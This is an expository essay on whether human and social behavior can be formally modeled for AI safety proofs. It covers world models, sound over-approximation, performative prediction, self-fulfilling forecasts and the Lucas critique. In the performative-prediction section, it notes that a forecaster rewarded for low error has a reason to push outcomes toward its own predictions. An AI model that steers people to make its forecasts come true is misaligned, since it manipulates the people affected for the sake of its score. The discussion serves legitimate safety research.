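# Whether Human Behavior and Social Systems Can Be Formally Modeled for Safety Proofs

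## What does a safety proof need from a model of people?

Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, instead of testing it case by case. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers and to the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. Researchers now propose extending it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose effects outside the computer usually depend on how people act, such as the driver in the next lane, the patient who reads the advice, or the trader on the other side of the deal. A proof about those effects therefore needs a mathematical description of what people do, and how good that description can be is an open question.

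*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The tool returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. A yes holds for the modeled system in the modeled environment. If the real environment does something the model leaves out, the proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer guarantees that the real system has the property.

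In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a research program on this scheme. They use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the specification holds in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

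How much of the world a safety proof has to model depends on what the specification is about. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates code from one programming language to another. The new program must do what the old one did and have no known kinds of security hole, so the world model only needs to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is a much harder case, because whether advice does harm depends on what happens after someone reads it. The reader may follow it, ignore it, misread it or pass it on to a friend. The world model can leave the reader out if the specification is only about the chatbot's outputs, but not if it is about their outcomes.

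For a medical diagnosis system, Dalrymple and colleagues list models of the human body and of environmental factors. Those models may be enough to guarantee a correct diagnosis, but they would not be enough to guarantee recovery, because patients decide for themselves whether to take their pills.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model meant to block harmful outputs must forecast the social world as well as the physical one, which will require advances in science. Physical theories have fairly sharp limits of validity (Newton's mechanics works far below the speed of light), explain a lot of data with few assumptions, and usually predict. In his view, theories in history, psychology and economics have fuzzy limits and modest predictive claims. This is a general argument, and he does not measure any field's record. It does explain why engineers cannot simply use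 an existing model of people as they would a model of a spring.

### Sound models and useless ones

A safety proof needs a model that allows everything the real system can do, though the model may also allow things the system can't do. If every behavior the model allows meets the specification, then every real behavior meets it too. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50. This bound is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and an engineer needs nothing more precise if the equipment fails at 60.

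An over-approximation includes extra behaviors, so when it errs, it rejects something that is in fact safe. Another example in the same essay is a test to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. It would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

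The main choice in modeling people is between probability and nondeterminism. A probabilistic model assigns each behavior a number, such as a 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps off the curb. A nondeterministic model lists only the possible behaviors, so the proof must hold whether the pedestrian steps off or stays, and no one has to justify the 0.02. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both by defining a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one, while a larger set leaves open which distribution is right. Existing software can check models that combine the two. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that handles Markov decision processes, in which nondeterministic choices alternate with chance events and the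 choices can represent an adversary's actions.

A safety proof needs to model what people know when they choose, as well as what they might do. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) show why in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, using a fair coin and an adversary who tries to match it. If the adversary commits before the flip, the two match with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary chooses after the flip, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and no narrower range can be proved. Pedestrians and traders are often like the second adversary, because they choose after seeing what the machine has done.

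That last statement about the coin is a vacuous guarantee, meaning it is true but useless. Vacuity arises either because the proved bound excludes nothing, as with the coin, or because the model allows so much that no action worth taking can pass the verifier. Seshia and colleagues expect the second problem for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where an over-approximate model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

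Robots in crowds have the same problem. In the "freezing robot problem", a planner judges every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to overly cautious predictions about each pedestrian, which together cover all the free space. According to *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), performance fell by a factor of three in one experiment at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, while in another the robot froze completely only at 0.55. So a guarantee can become much less useful well before it is strictly vacuous.

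Better forecasts of each pedestrian do not fully solve this problem. The 2018 paper repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's exact path, if its planner has no model of how people and robots make way for each other. One compromise is to plan for a smaller set of behaviors. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) argues that predicting every state a person could reach is too conservative, and uses a model of how people decide to compute a smaller set. This gives the robot room to move, but the proof again depends on that model.

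### One robot, three proofs

Suppose a warehouse robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop after its sensors detect a person nearby, and its specification requires it to be still before anyone can reach it. This example is invented and ignores the distance the robot travels while braking.

A safety proof can rely on a prediction of how people will behave. Suppose an engineer films people in a warehouse and picks a speed that 99.9% of them stay under, say 1.5 meters per second. At that speed a person covers 0.75 m in half a second, so the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 0.75 m. Over 10,000 encounters, the assumption fails about 10 times. Not every failure causes an injury, since the fast walker must also be heading for the robot. But if the encounters are independent, the chance of no violations in all 10,000 is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The 99.9% figure also describes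 only the people filmed. If workers learn that the robot always gives way and start cutting in front of it, the share may drop to 99%, which would mean about 100 violations in 10,000 encounters.

**Bound.** The engineer gives up on the distribution and assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s. Nobody then covers more than 1 m in half a second, so 1 m of clearance is enough whatever people intend to do. The proof needs no psychology, but the bound has to be right. If someone runs at 5 m/s, they cover 2.5 m in that time and the guarantee is false. The engineer can raise the bound to 10 m/s, roughly a sprinter's pace, but the clearance then grows to 5 m. A robot in a narrow aisle with people nearby will hardly move, which makes the guarantee true but nearly useless.

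One approach is to **exclude** people from the model. An engineer can fence off the machine and prove that its motor gets current only while the gate is locked. The lock has only a few states, so a verifier can check them all, and the model doesn't need walking speeds. But the proof still assumes that people don't climb the fence, stand inside when the gate closes or tape down the switch.

Much of the work on people and proofs takes one of these approaches. Economists, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers try to predict how people will behave. Some roboticists bound what a human body can do, and game theorists look for guarantees that hold whatever an opponent does. Some advocates of guaranteed-safe AI would exclude people by limiting the method to domains that need no model of them.

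Predictive models of people have already been used in verification tools. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) describes translating a cognitive model of human walking into a form that a model checker can process. The researchers used the result to compute control plans for robots moving among people. The translation worked, but it exposed weaknesses in the model. The simulated people were most likely to walk in wavy lines, and in many cases they had a substantial probability of leaving the map because the model didn't account for the map's edge. A model checker will compute exact probabilities from such a model, even though the researchers describe their treatment of human variability as a rough estimate.

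Engineers can also check an assumption while the machine runs. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can monitor efficiently. For example, a robot can measure how fast someone is approaching and switch to a more cautious mode when the speed passes 2 m/s. This helps most when the warning comes early, because a robot that first detects a runner 1 m away has no time to respond. Speed is also easier to measure than whether a reader will act on a piece of advice.

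### Listing what people might do

In their one short passage on people, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will in many cases have to include human behavior. They find it "dubious to presuppose" a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They conclude that interpretability and accuracy may in some cases be incompatible.

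Interpretability matters because people have to check the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. An opaque trained simulator ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and formally verified abstractions of physical law rank higher still. A neural network that predicted human behavior very accurately would still rank low, because no auditor could tell when it was about to go wrong.

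One proposal is to model people nondeterministically. The world model would list each person's possible behaviors, and the verifier would have to confirm that the specification holds for every combination. An auditor can read such a list. A system could also use rigorous models of its sensors and less rigorous ones of its interactions with society.

The suggestion works well for the warehouse, where the list of everything a body can do in half a second is short. It works badly for the chatbot, because what a reader might do with a piece of advice over the following year includes nearly everything people do, and a sound list cannot omit any of it. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) finds human behavior so rich that even second-order methods, which assign probabilities to probabilities, have trouble covering a wide enough range of alternatives. Nondeterminism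 therefore removes the need for an accurate forecast but introduces a risk of vacuity. The paper does not work through a social case that shows how to avoid this risk. In its driving example, the authors expect the models, including those of humans, to be stochastic, which is a return to prediction.

Dalrymple and colleagues do answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the model can include uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI could endanger humanity by reliably carrying out complicated plans only if the world can be modeled well enough. Finally, they point out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

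The reply about dangerous plans is weaker for people than for machines, because a manipulator needs only one plan that works on some people, while a proof has to cover everyone the system meets. Making assumptions explicit does help auditors, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds is right that it does not make the assumptions true. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He prefers threat modeling, which means listing directly what could go wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says they remain challenging to construct.

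### How wrong may the model be?

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts a number on the match between model and world. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)^n.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e, and at each later step with at least the same probability, given that it was right at all earlier steps. The proof applies as long as the model is right. The result is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the actual probability may be higher because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

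With e = 0.001, the floor falls to about 0.37 at n = 1,000. If a step lasts one second, the guarantee from a model that is right 99.9% of the time drops to 37% in less than 17 minutes. Keeping the floor at 99% over the same 1,000 steps requires an e of about 0.00001. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing n by deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. For 100 steps, the floor is about 0.90, but over ten such periods in a row it falls back to 0.37 unless each new verification uses new observations to lower e.

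The words "given that" mean that the limit e must hold at every step, whatever happened before. If an engineer knows only that the model errs in 0.1% of cases on average, errors may depend on earlier events, and the engineer can safely conclude only the weaker floor, 1 − ne. For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that floor is zero, which guarantees nothing. People remember earlier encounters, so the weaker formula is often the right one.

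All of this assumes that someone knows e. An engineer can estimate e for a mechanical part by running trials. About 3,000 independent trials without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that e is below 0.001, and a limit of 0.00001 takes about 300,000. With people, each step of that method is doubtful. The trials have to come from the same population and circumstances as the later use. They also have to test the right thing. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or control can also lead to unsafe decisions. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), many realistic settings have no true world model to compare with the one under test.

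The most serious problem with e is that it can change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and that a safety record from a million test miles might then no longer hold. They raise this against testing, but it applies equally to a proof whose e comes from the same miles. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that people's reactions also shift within a single encounter, depending on the path the robot takes. An engineer who makes the robot more cautious to satisfy the verifier may therefore change how people behave around it, and the value of e measured before the change may no longer hold.

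## Can a prediction about people stay true once they hear it?

People react to what others say about them, as well as to what a machine does near them. When people act on a published forecast, their actions can make it come true or fail. A world model of people has this problem whenever its outputs reach the people it describes.

The best-known example is a parable in the sociologist Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, a rumor spreads that a solvent bank is failing, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to new behavior, which then makes the belief true. By contrast, he notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people heard it, only in a footnote.

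Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers, claiming that they broke strikes, and the exclusion left many of them with few ways to get a job except by breaking strikes. He reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. He also warns that a false prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along. The same warning applies to anyone who validates a world model by its track record, since the forecasts may have been accurate only because people acted on them.

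Karl Popper called this influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes. His main argument against historical prediction, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is instead that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and nobody can predict history because nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. Popper limited this conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and he accepted that economists can predict what would happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore counts much more against a guarantee that spans decades than against one that covers the next hour.

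The financier Soros (2014) argues more broadly in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* that people imperfectly understand the situations they take part in (fallibility) and that their views also change those situations (reflexivity). *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) describes this as two functions, one for understanding the world and one for changing it, joined by a pair of feedback loops. Soros concludes that economists cannot find universal laws like Newton's. He accepts that reflexivity is common sense but complains that economists have ignored it. That complaint goes too far, because economists had been publishing proofs about forecasts that affect their own outcomes since 1954, and the Lucas critique makes a related point about policy. His principle also gives no measure of how strong the feedback is in a particular case, which an engineer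 would need to know.

### Some forecast is correct

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that under fairly mild conditions a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and the result is then f(p). The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never cause a jump in the result, at least one such p exists.

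The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but when the forecast is a single number, a graph of the result f(p) against the forecast p is enough. At p = 0 the result cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the line f(p) = p, where the forecast matches the result.

As an invented example, suppose an app forecasts the share p of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. Drivers avoid the route they expect to be crowded, and the share who take the bridge is

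f(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p.

If the app publishes a forecast of 0.70, only 0.50 of the drivers take the bridge. If it publishes that result the next day, 0.60 take it. The following results are 0.55, 0.575 and about 0.56, approaching the fixed point of 0.85/1.5, or about 0.57. Each round halves the error and reverses its sign. The app approaches the correct forecast by publishing the previous day's result, without needing the formula.

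Now suppose drivers react more strongly:

f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p,

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The fixed point is 1.2/2.5 = 0.48, so a correct forecast still exists. But if the app starts close to it, at 0.50, the results are 0.45, 0.525, 0.41, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.71. Every round makes the error one and a half times larger, until the whole city alternates between the bridge and the tunnel.

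The app could fix this by publishing the average of its last forecast and the last result. Its forecasts then run 0.50, 0.475, 0.481, and settle near 0.48. This works only if the app can try repeatedly and drivers react the same way each time. An election forecaster gets one attempt, so they would have to know f in advance. Researchers don't even agree on which way f slopes for voters. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, they still dispute whether early leaders usually widen their lead or lose part of it.

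There can also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's parable, a forecast that few depositors will withdraw their money is correct if people believe it, and so is a forecast that nearly all will. Whoever publishes the forecast therefore helps determine whether the bank survives, and can be accurate either way. A safety specification that required only correct forecasts would allow a forecast that ruins the bank.

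The result is also harder to extend when the forecast has to be right on average in an uncertain economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets in this case and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### The bar that a shared forecast cannot get right

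The total for the bridge plausibly changes gradually with the forecast, because some drivers switch to the tunnel when they hear 0.55 and others only at 0.65. If everyone switches at the same forecast, the total jumps and there may be no correct forecast.

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives an example named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They know only the attendance in past weeks. If they all believe a forecast below 60, all 100 go, and if they all believe a forecast of 60 or more, nobody goes. Attendance, f, therefore jumps from 100 to 0 when the forecast reaches 60, and it never equals the forecast.

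Arthur then simulated people who do not share a forecast. He wrote several dozen simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Weekly attendance kept changing, but its average always converged to 60. On average, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, though people kept switching rules.

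The average is therefore predictable even though no shared forecast of a particular night can be right. How useful that is depends on the safety specification. An owner planning the year's beer orders can rely on an average of 60, but a fire inspector with a limit of 80 cannot, because the average does not limit any single night. The result also comes only from a simulation with fixed rules. Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if smarter rules changed it qualitatively, but he did not test them in the paper.

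### People who want to be unpredictable

Drivers and bar-goers don't care whether the forecast is right, but Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered people who want to prove it wrong, as often happens in cards, business, love and war. Such a person gains more from surprising the predictor than they could lose by choosing a worse option. Scriven also assumes that this person has all the predictor's information about them, and enough time and computing power to work out what it implies.

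To prove this, suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will choose option A. The person works this out and chooses something else. So the information either implied something false or implied nothing about the choice. Keeping the prediction secret does not help, because the person can reconstruct it. A third party who knows the person's motive can predict that they won't choose A, but with 100 options this rules out only one. Scriven adds that the person can defeat statistical predictions in the same way, by changing how often they choose each option.

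In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply, the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Richardson found a hidden assumption in Scriven's proof. The predictor has to simulate the avoider, including the avoider's attempt to reconstruct the prediction, and the avoider has to simulate the predictor. The computation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and Scriven assumes that both can finish. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept this. If the predictor cannot finish, there is no prediction for the avoider to refute, and if only the predictor finishes, the prediction can succeed.

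Lewis and Richardson also consider giving the avoider unlimited time. If both sides have unlimited time and the assumption is false, neither ever stops calculating. The avoider would then have to be able to calculate forever, which they do not accept as possible even in principle.

They seem right that Scriven did not prove the existence of a person whom no predictor could predict. But they grant that for any particular predictor, there could be an avoider it cannot predict. Even this weaker result is a problem for safety proofs, because a deployed AI system is a particular predictor with limited computing power, and its opponents may have more. Publishing the world model so that auditors can check it also gives those opponents much of the information that an avoider needs in Scriven's argument.

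None of this requires human behavior to be random. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from "embedded" prediction by one inside it. Scriven's avoider could not reconstruct an outside observer's calculations, but every real forecaster is embedded.

### Rational players who fail to learn

Foster and Young (2001) found in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that prediction can fail even when nobody is trying to be unpredictable. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. If the prize is a dollar, each player does best by choosing heads half the time, and each can correctly predict the other's probabilities.

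Foster and Young then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, which depend on the coins shown. Only the players know how much they value each prize. Suppose A notices a pattern, expects B to play tails, and plays tails to match. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomizing. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. After ten rounds there are only finitely many histories that a prediction could be based on, while the values of the prizes can be any numbers in a range. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero.

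This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and it holds for every learning rule and every set of prior beliefs. Its assumptions are these:

- Two players repeat a finite game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both to randomize over all their options.
- A small random amount changes each payoff once, before play begins, and only the player concerned sees the result.
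- Both players are perfectly rational, value future rounds less than present ones, and learn about each other only from the actions they see.

If the random changes to the payoffs are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's predicted probabilities does not go to zero. For any finite game with normally distributed payoff changes, Foster and Young prove only that this failure has a positive probability. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims in its published abstract that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", whereas a preprint claimed that they are substantially wrong in almost every period.

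The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. It doesn't apply to a player who tosses a coin whenever two options are nearly equal, and most people are probably closer to that than to Foster and Young's players. It also applies only to the players, not to an observer. Foster and Young point out that an observer may see regular averages, as Arthur did at his simulated bar, but a robot competing with a pedestrian for a gap is one of the players.

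Public forecasts can stay accurate in the long run even though everyone acts on them. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008), an algorithm publishes a prediction each round and all players respond to it rationally. The algorithm is calibrated, which roughly means that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The overall frequencies of play converge to mixtures of the game's equilibria, and the public predictions are often close to an equilibrium. As with the bar, none of this guarantees an accurate forecast in any single round.

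### Retraining on the reaction

Machine-learning engineers usually respond to changing behavior by retraining their model on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to that model. The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data the model itself brings about:

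PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues show that these goals differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To illustrate with numbers chosen for this report, suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. A second kind of coin behaves the same way with heads and tails swapped. The table gives the results for three forecasters.

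| Forecaster | Forecast for heads | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reaction | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

Only the stable forecast matches the true chance. The optimal forecast overstates the coin's bias, because this makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for low error therefore has a reason to influence the outcome, which is why some researchers want AI forecasters whose predictions cannot affect whether they come true.

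Retraining reaches a stable model if people do not react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction by a sensitivity, written s here. When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of data may move by at most s times that amount. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", which is how much probability has to shift, multiplied by how far. If the loss is smooth with constant β and strongly convex with constant γ (roughly, upper and lower limits on how curved it is), retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

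s < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most sβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so this bound guarantees convergence only when s is below 1. This explains the bridge example, where the forecasts settled down when s was 0.5 but not when it was 1.5.

Above this threshold, Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges. They also show that retraining can fail to converge at any positive sensitivity if the loss is smooth but not strongly convex. Even when retraining fails, a stable model exists if the set of possible models is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite, much as in the 1954 result. But if the reaction to the forecast jumps, there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained forecast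 alternates between high and low forever, as a shared forecast would at Arthur's bar.

Stability also does not guarantee a good outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data. The gap between them grows in proportion to s. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which one can minimize the performative risk directly.

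The framework's main appeal is that it doesn't require a theory of what people want. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the framework assumes that people's reactions are smooth, while work on strategic classification usually starts from their goals. But it also assumes that D never changes, so the same model must produce the same reaction each time it is deployed. Drivers who have been misled three Fridays in a row may well stop listening to the app. Perdomo and colleagues expect D to be unknown in most applications, and their experiment does not measure it. They used real credit data but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula, so the results are evidence about the algorithm but provide little evidence about borrowers.

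*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence the data but still make predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then examines whether such predictors are valuable. A correct forecast of a bank run would pass the same kind of test, even if it helped cause the run.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) contains the more worrying result for a safety proof. It considers an app that learns from its existing users but must work for all potential users, when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail, so the test results are excellent but misleading. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the resulting error can be, but they also find that the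 more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it. However, they find that retraining on data already distorted by people's reactions can improve the guarantee.

Developers could at least identify the systems for which this matters most. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes a matrix that rates a model by how strongly it can change its environment and how severe those changes would be. These ratings help developers decide where to be careful, but a verifier can't use them as bounds.

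### A range that contains the reaction

A safety proof does not need a forecast that comes true exactly. It needs a set of outcomes P that all meet the safety specification, and a proof that the result stays in P after any forecast the system may publish. If the system may publish any forecast in P, the condition is

f(P) ⊆ P,

meaning that every forecast in P leads to a result in P.

Suppose the bridge and tunnel are both safe as long as between 40% and 70% of drivers take the bridge. With f(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p, a forecast of 40% leads to 65% of drivers taking the bridge, and a forecast of 70% leads to 50%. Every forecast in the safe range therefore leads to a result between 50% and 65%, which is also in the safe range, so the proof succeeds. It does not require the app to find the fixed point or be right on any particular day.

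The proof also tolerates some ignorance of f. Suppose an engineer knows only that the true result lies within d of such a straight line, whose slope has size s. A forecast that is w away from the fixed point then leads to a result at most sw + d away from it. This is no more than w as long as s is below 1 and

w ≥ d/(1 − s).

For s = 0.5 and d = 0.05, w has to be at least 0.10, so the app can guarantee that between about 47% and 67% of drivers take the bridge. For s = 0.9 and the same d, w has to be at least 0.5, and a range that extends 0.5 to each side can cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, in which case the guarantee rules nothing out. For f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p, the only ranges that work are the whole interval and the single point 0.48, which requires knowing f exactly.

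These guarantees restrict only what the app publishes, but other people can publish forecasts too, just as someone other than the bank's president started the rumor that ruined Merton's bank. If drivers might believe any forecast p from 0 to 1, no matter who makes it, then the share who take the bridge, f(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p, can be anywhere from 35% to 85%, and the safe range of 40% to 70% is no longer guaranteed.

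At Arthur's bar, no restriction on the published forecast is enough to prove the fire inspector's limit of 80. If everyone believes the forecast, any number below 60 brings in all 100 people, and any number that is 60 or more brings in nobody. So if P contains a number that is 60 or more, it must also contain 0, and a forecast of 0 brings in all 100. Every set P that meets the condition therefore contains 100, which is over the limit. The limit could be proved if a doorman stopped admitting people once 80 were inside, because it would then hold whatever anyone had predicted.

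## Why do patterns in past behavior break when the rules change?

People react to rules as well as to forecasts. A world model built from records of past behavior describes people who lived under the taxes, prices and loan criteria of the time. When a government or an AI system adopts a new rule, the same people may behave differently, so the pattern in the records can disappear just when someone relies on it.

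Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) used this point against the models governments consulted when choosing economic policy. Economists now call his argument the Lucas critique. One of his targets was the Phillips curve, the pattern that unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. The forecasting models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas complained that this idea had gone from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of policy without any new theory to support it.

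### A proof that inflation creates jobs

An invented example shows how the critique defeats a safety proof. Suppose the unemployment rate, in percent, is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

and people have expected 2% inflation for decades. An engineer who has no data on expectations fits a line to the records and finds

6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The fit is perfect because the 6 is 5 plus half of the 2% inflation that people expected. The safety specification requires unemployment to stay at or below 4%. In the fitted model, 6% inflation gives 3% unemployment, so the verifier accepts a policy of 6% inflation.

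The policy works at first. Then workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation, the term in brackets falls to zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. Going back to 2% inflation raises unemployment to 7% for a while, because people still expect 6%.

More records would not have helped, because people expected 2% in every year the records covered. The engineer could even have measured the model's error rate e, which the formula (1 − e)^n requires, and found it to be zero.

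An engineer who knows that expectations matter can treat them nondeterministically. If people may expect inflation anywhere from 2% to 6%, then actual inflation of 6% gives unemployment between 3% and 5%. This proves that unemployment won't exceed 5%, but not that it will stay below 4%. The proof also needs a reason why nobody will expect inflation above 6%, because if people expected 10%, unemployment would be 7%.

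### Why the parameters depend on the rule

In the standard method that Lucas criticized, economists described the economy by an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables, such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data, then inserted different future values of x and compared the results.

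Lucas added a second equation for the policymaker,

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)),

where η is another random shock and λ describes the rule, for example how strongly a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises. The parameters θ summarize decisions about saving, hiring and prices. These decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on the rule. So θ is really θ(λ). A new rule changes the policy variables and also changes how people respond to them, but the standard method counted only the first effect.

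His own model of the Phillips curve shows that a new rule can change more than the intercept. Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own good. When it rises unexpectedly, they cannot tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are going up, and only the first is a reason to produce more. They therefore treat a fraction of the surprise as a real change in demand. That fraction is

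R/(R + G),

where R is the variance of prices between markets and G is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If R and G are equal, sellers respond to half of the surprise. If a new policy makes inflation so erratic that G quadruples, they respond to only a fifth of it, and the same surprise produces 40% as much extra output as before. An engineer who had added expected inflation to the model but kept the slope of 0.5 would still be wrong.

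The errors can be large. Lucas examined earlier estimates of how much a tax credit for buying equipment raises investment, which assumed that firms expect any credit to last forever. But a government fighting a recession offers a temporary credit so that firms will buy now instead of later. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, he calculated that a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied. In the extreme case of a credit that comes often and never lasts, the factor was about 7. He expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce the 4.5 figure somewhat.

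Lucas praised the models' short-run forecasting record, but he noted that forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and adjusting them by the size of recent errors. If θ drifts in this way, forecasts for the next quarter can be accurate while the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is infinite. Likewise, if a developer offers a good forecasting record as evidence for a world model, that record is only weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of actions nobody has tried.

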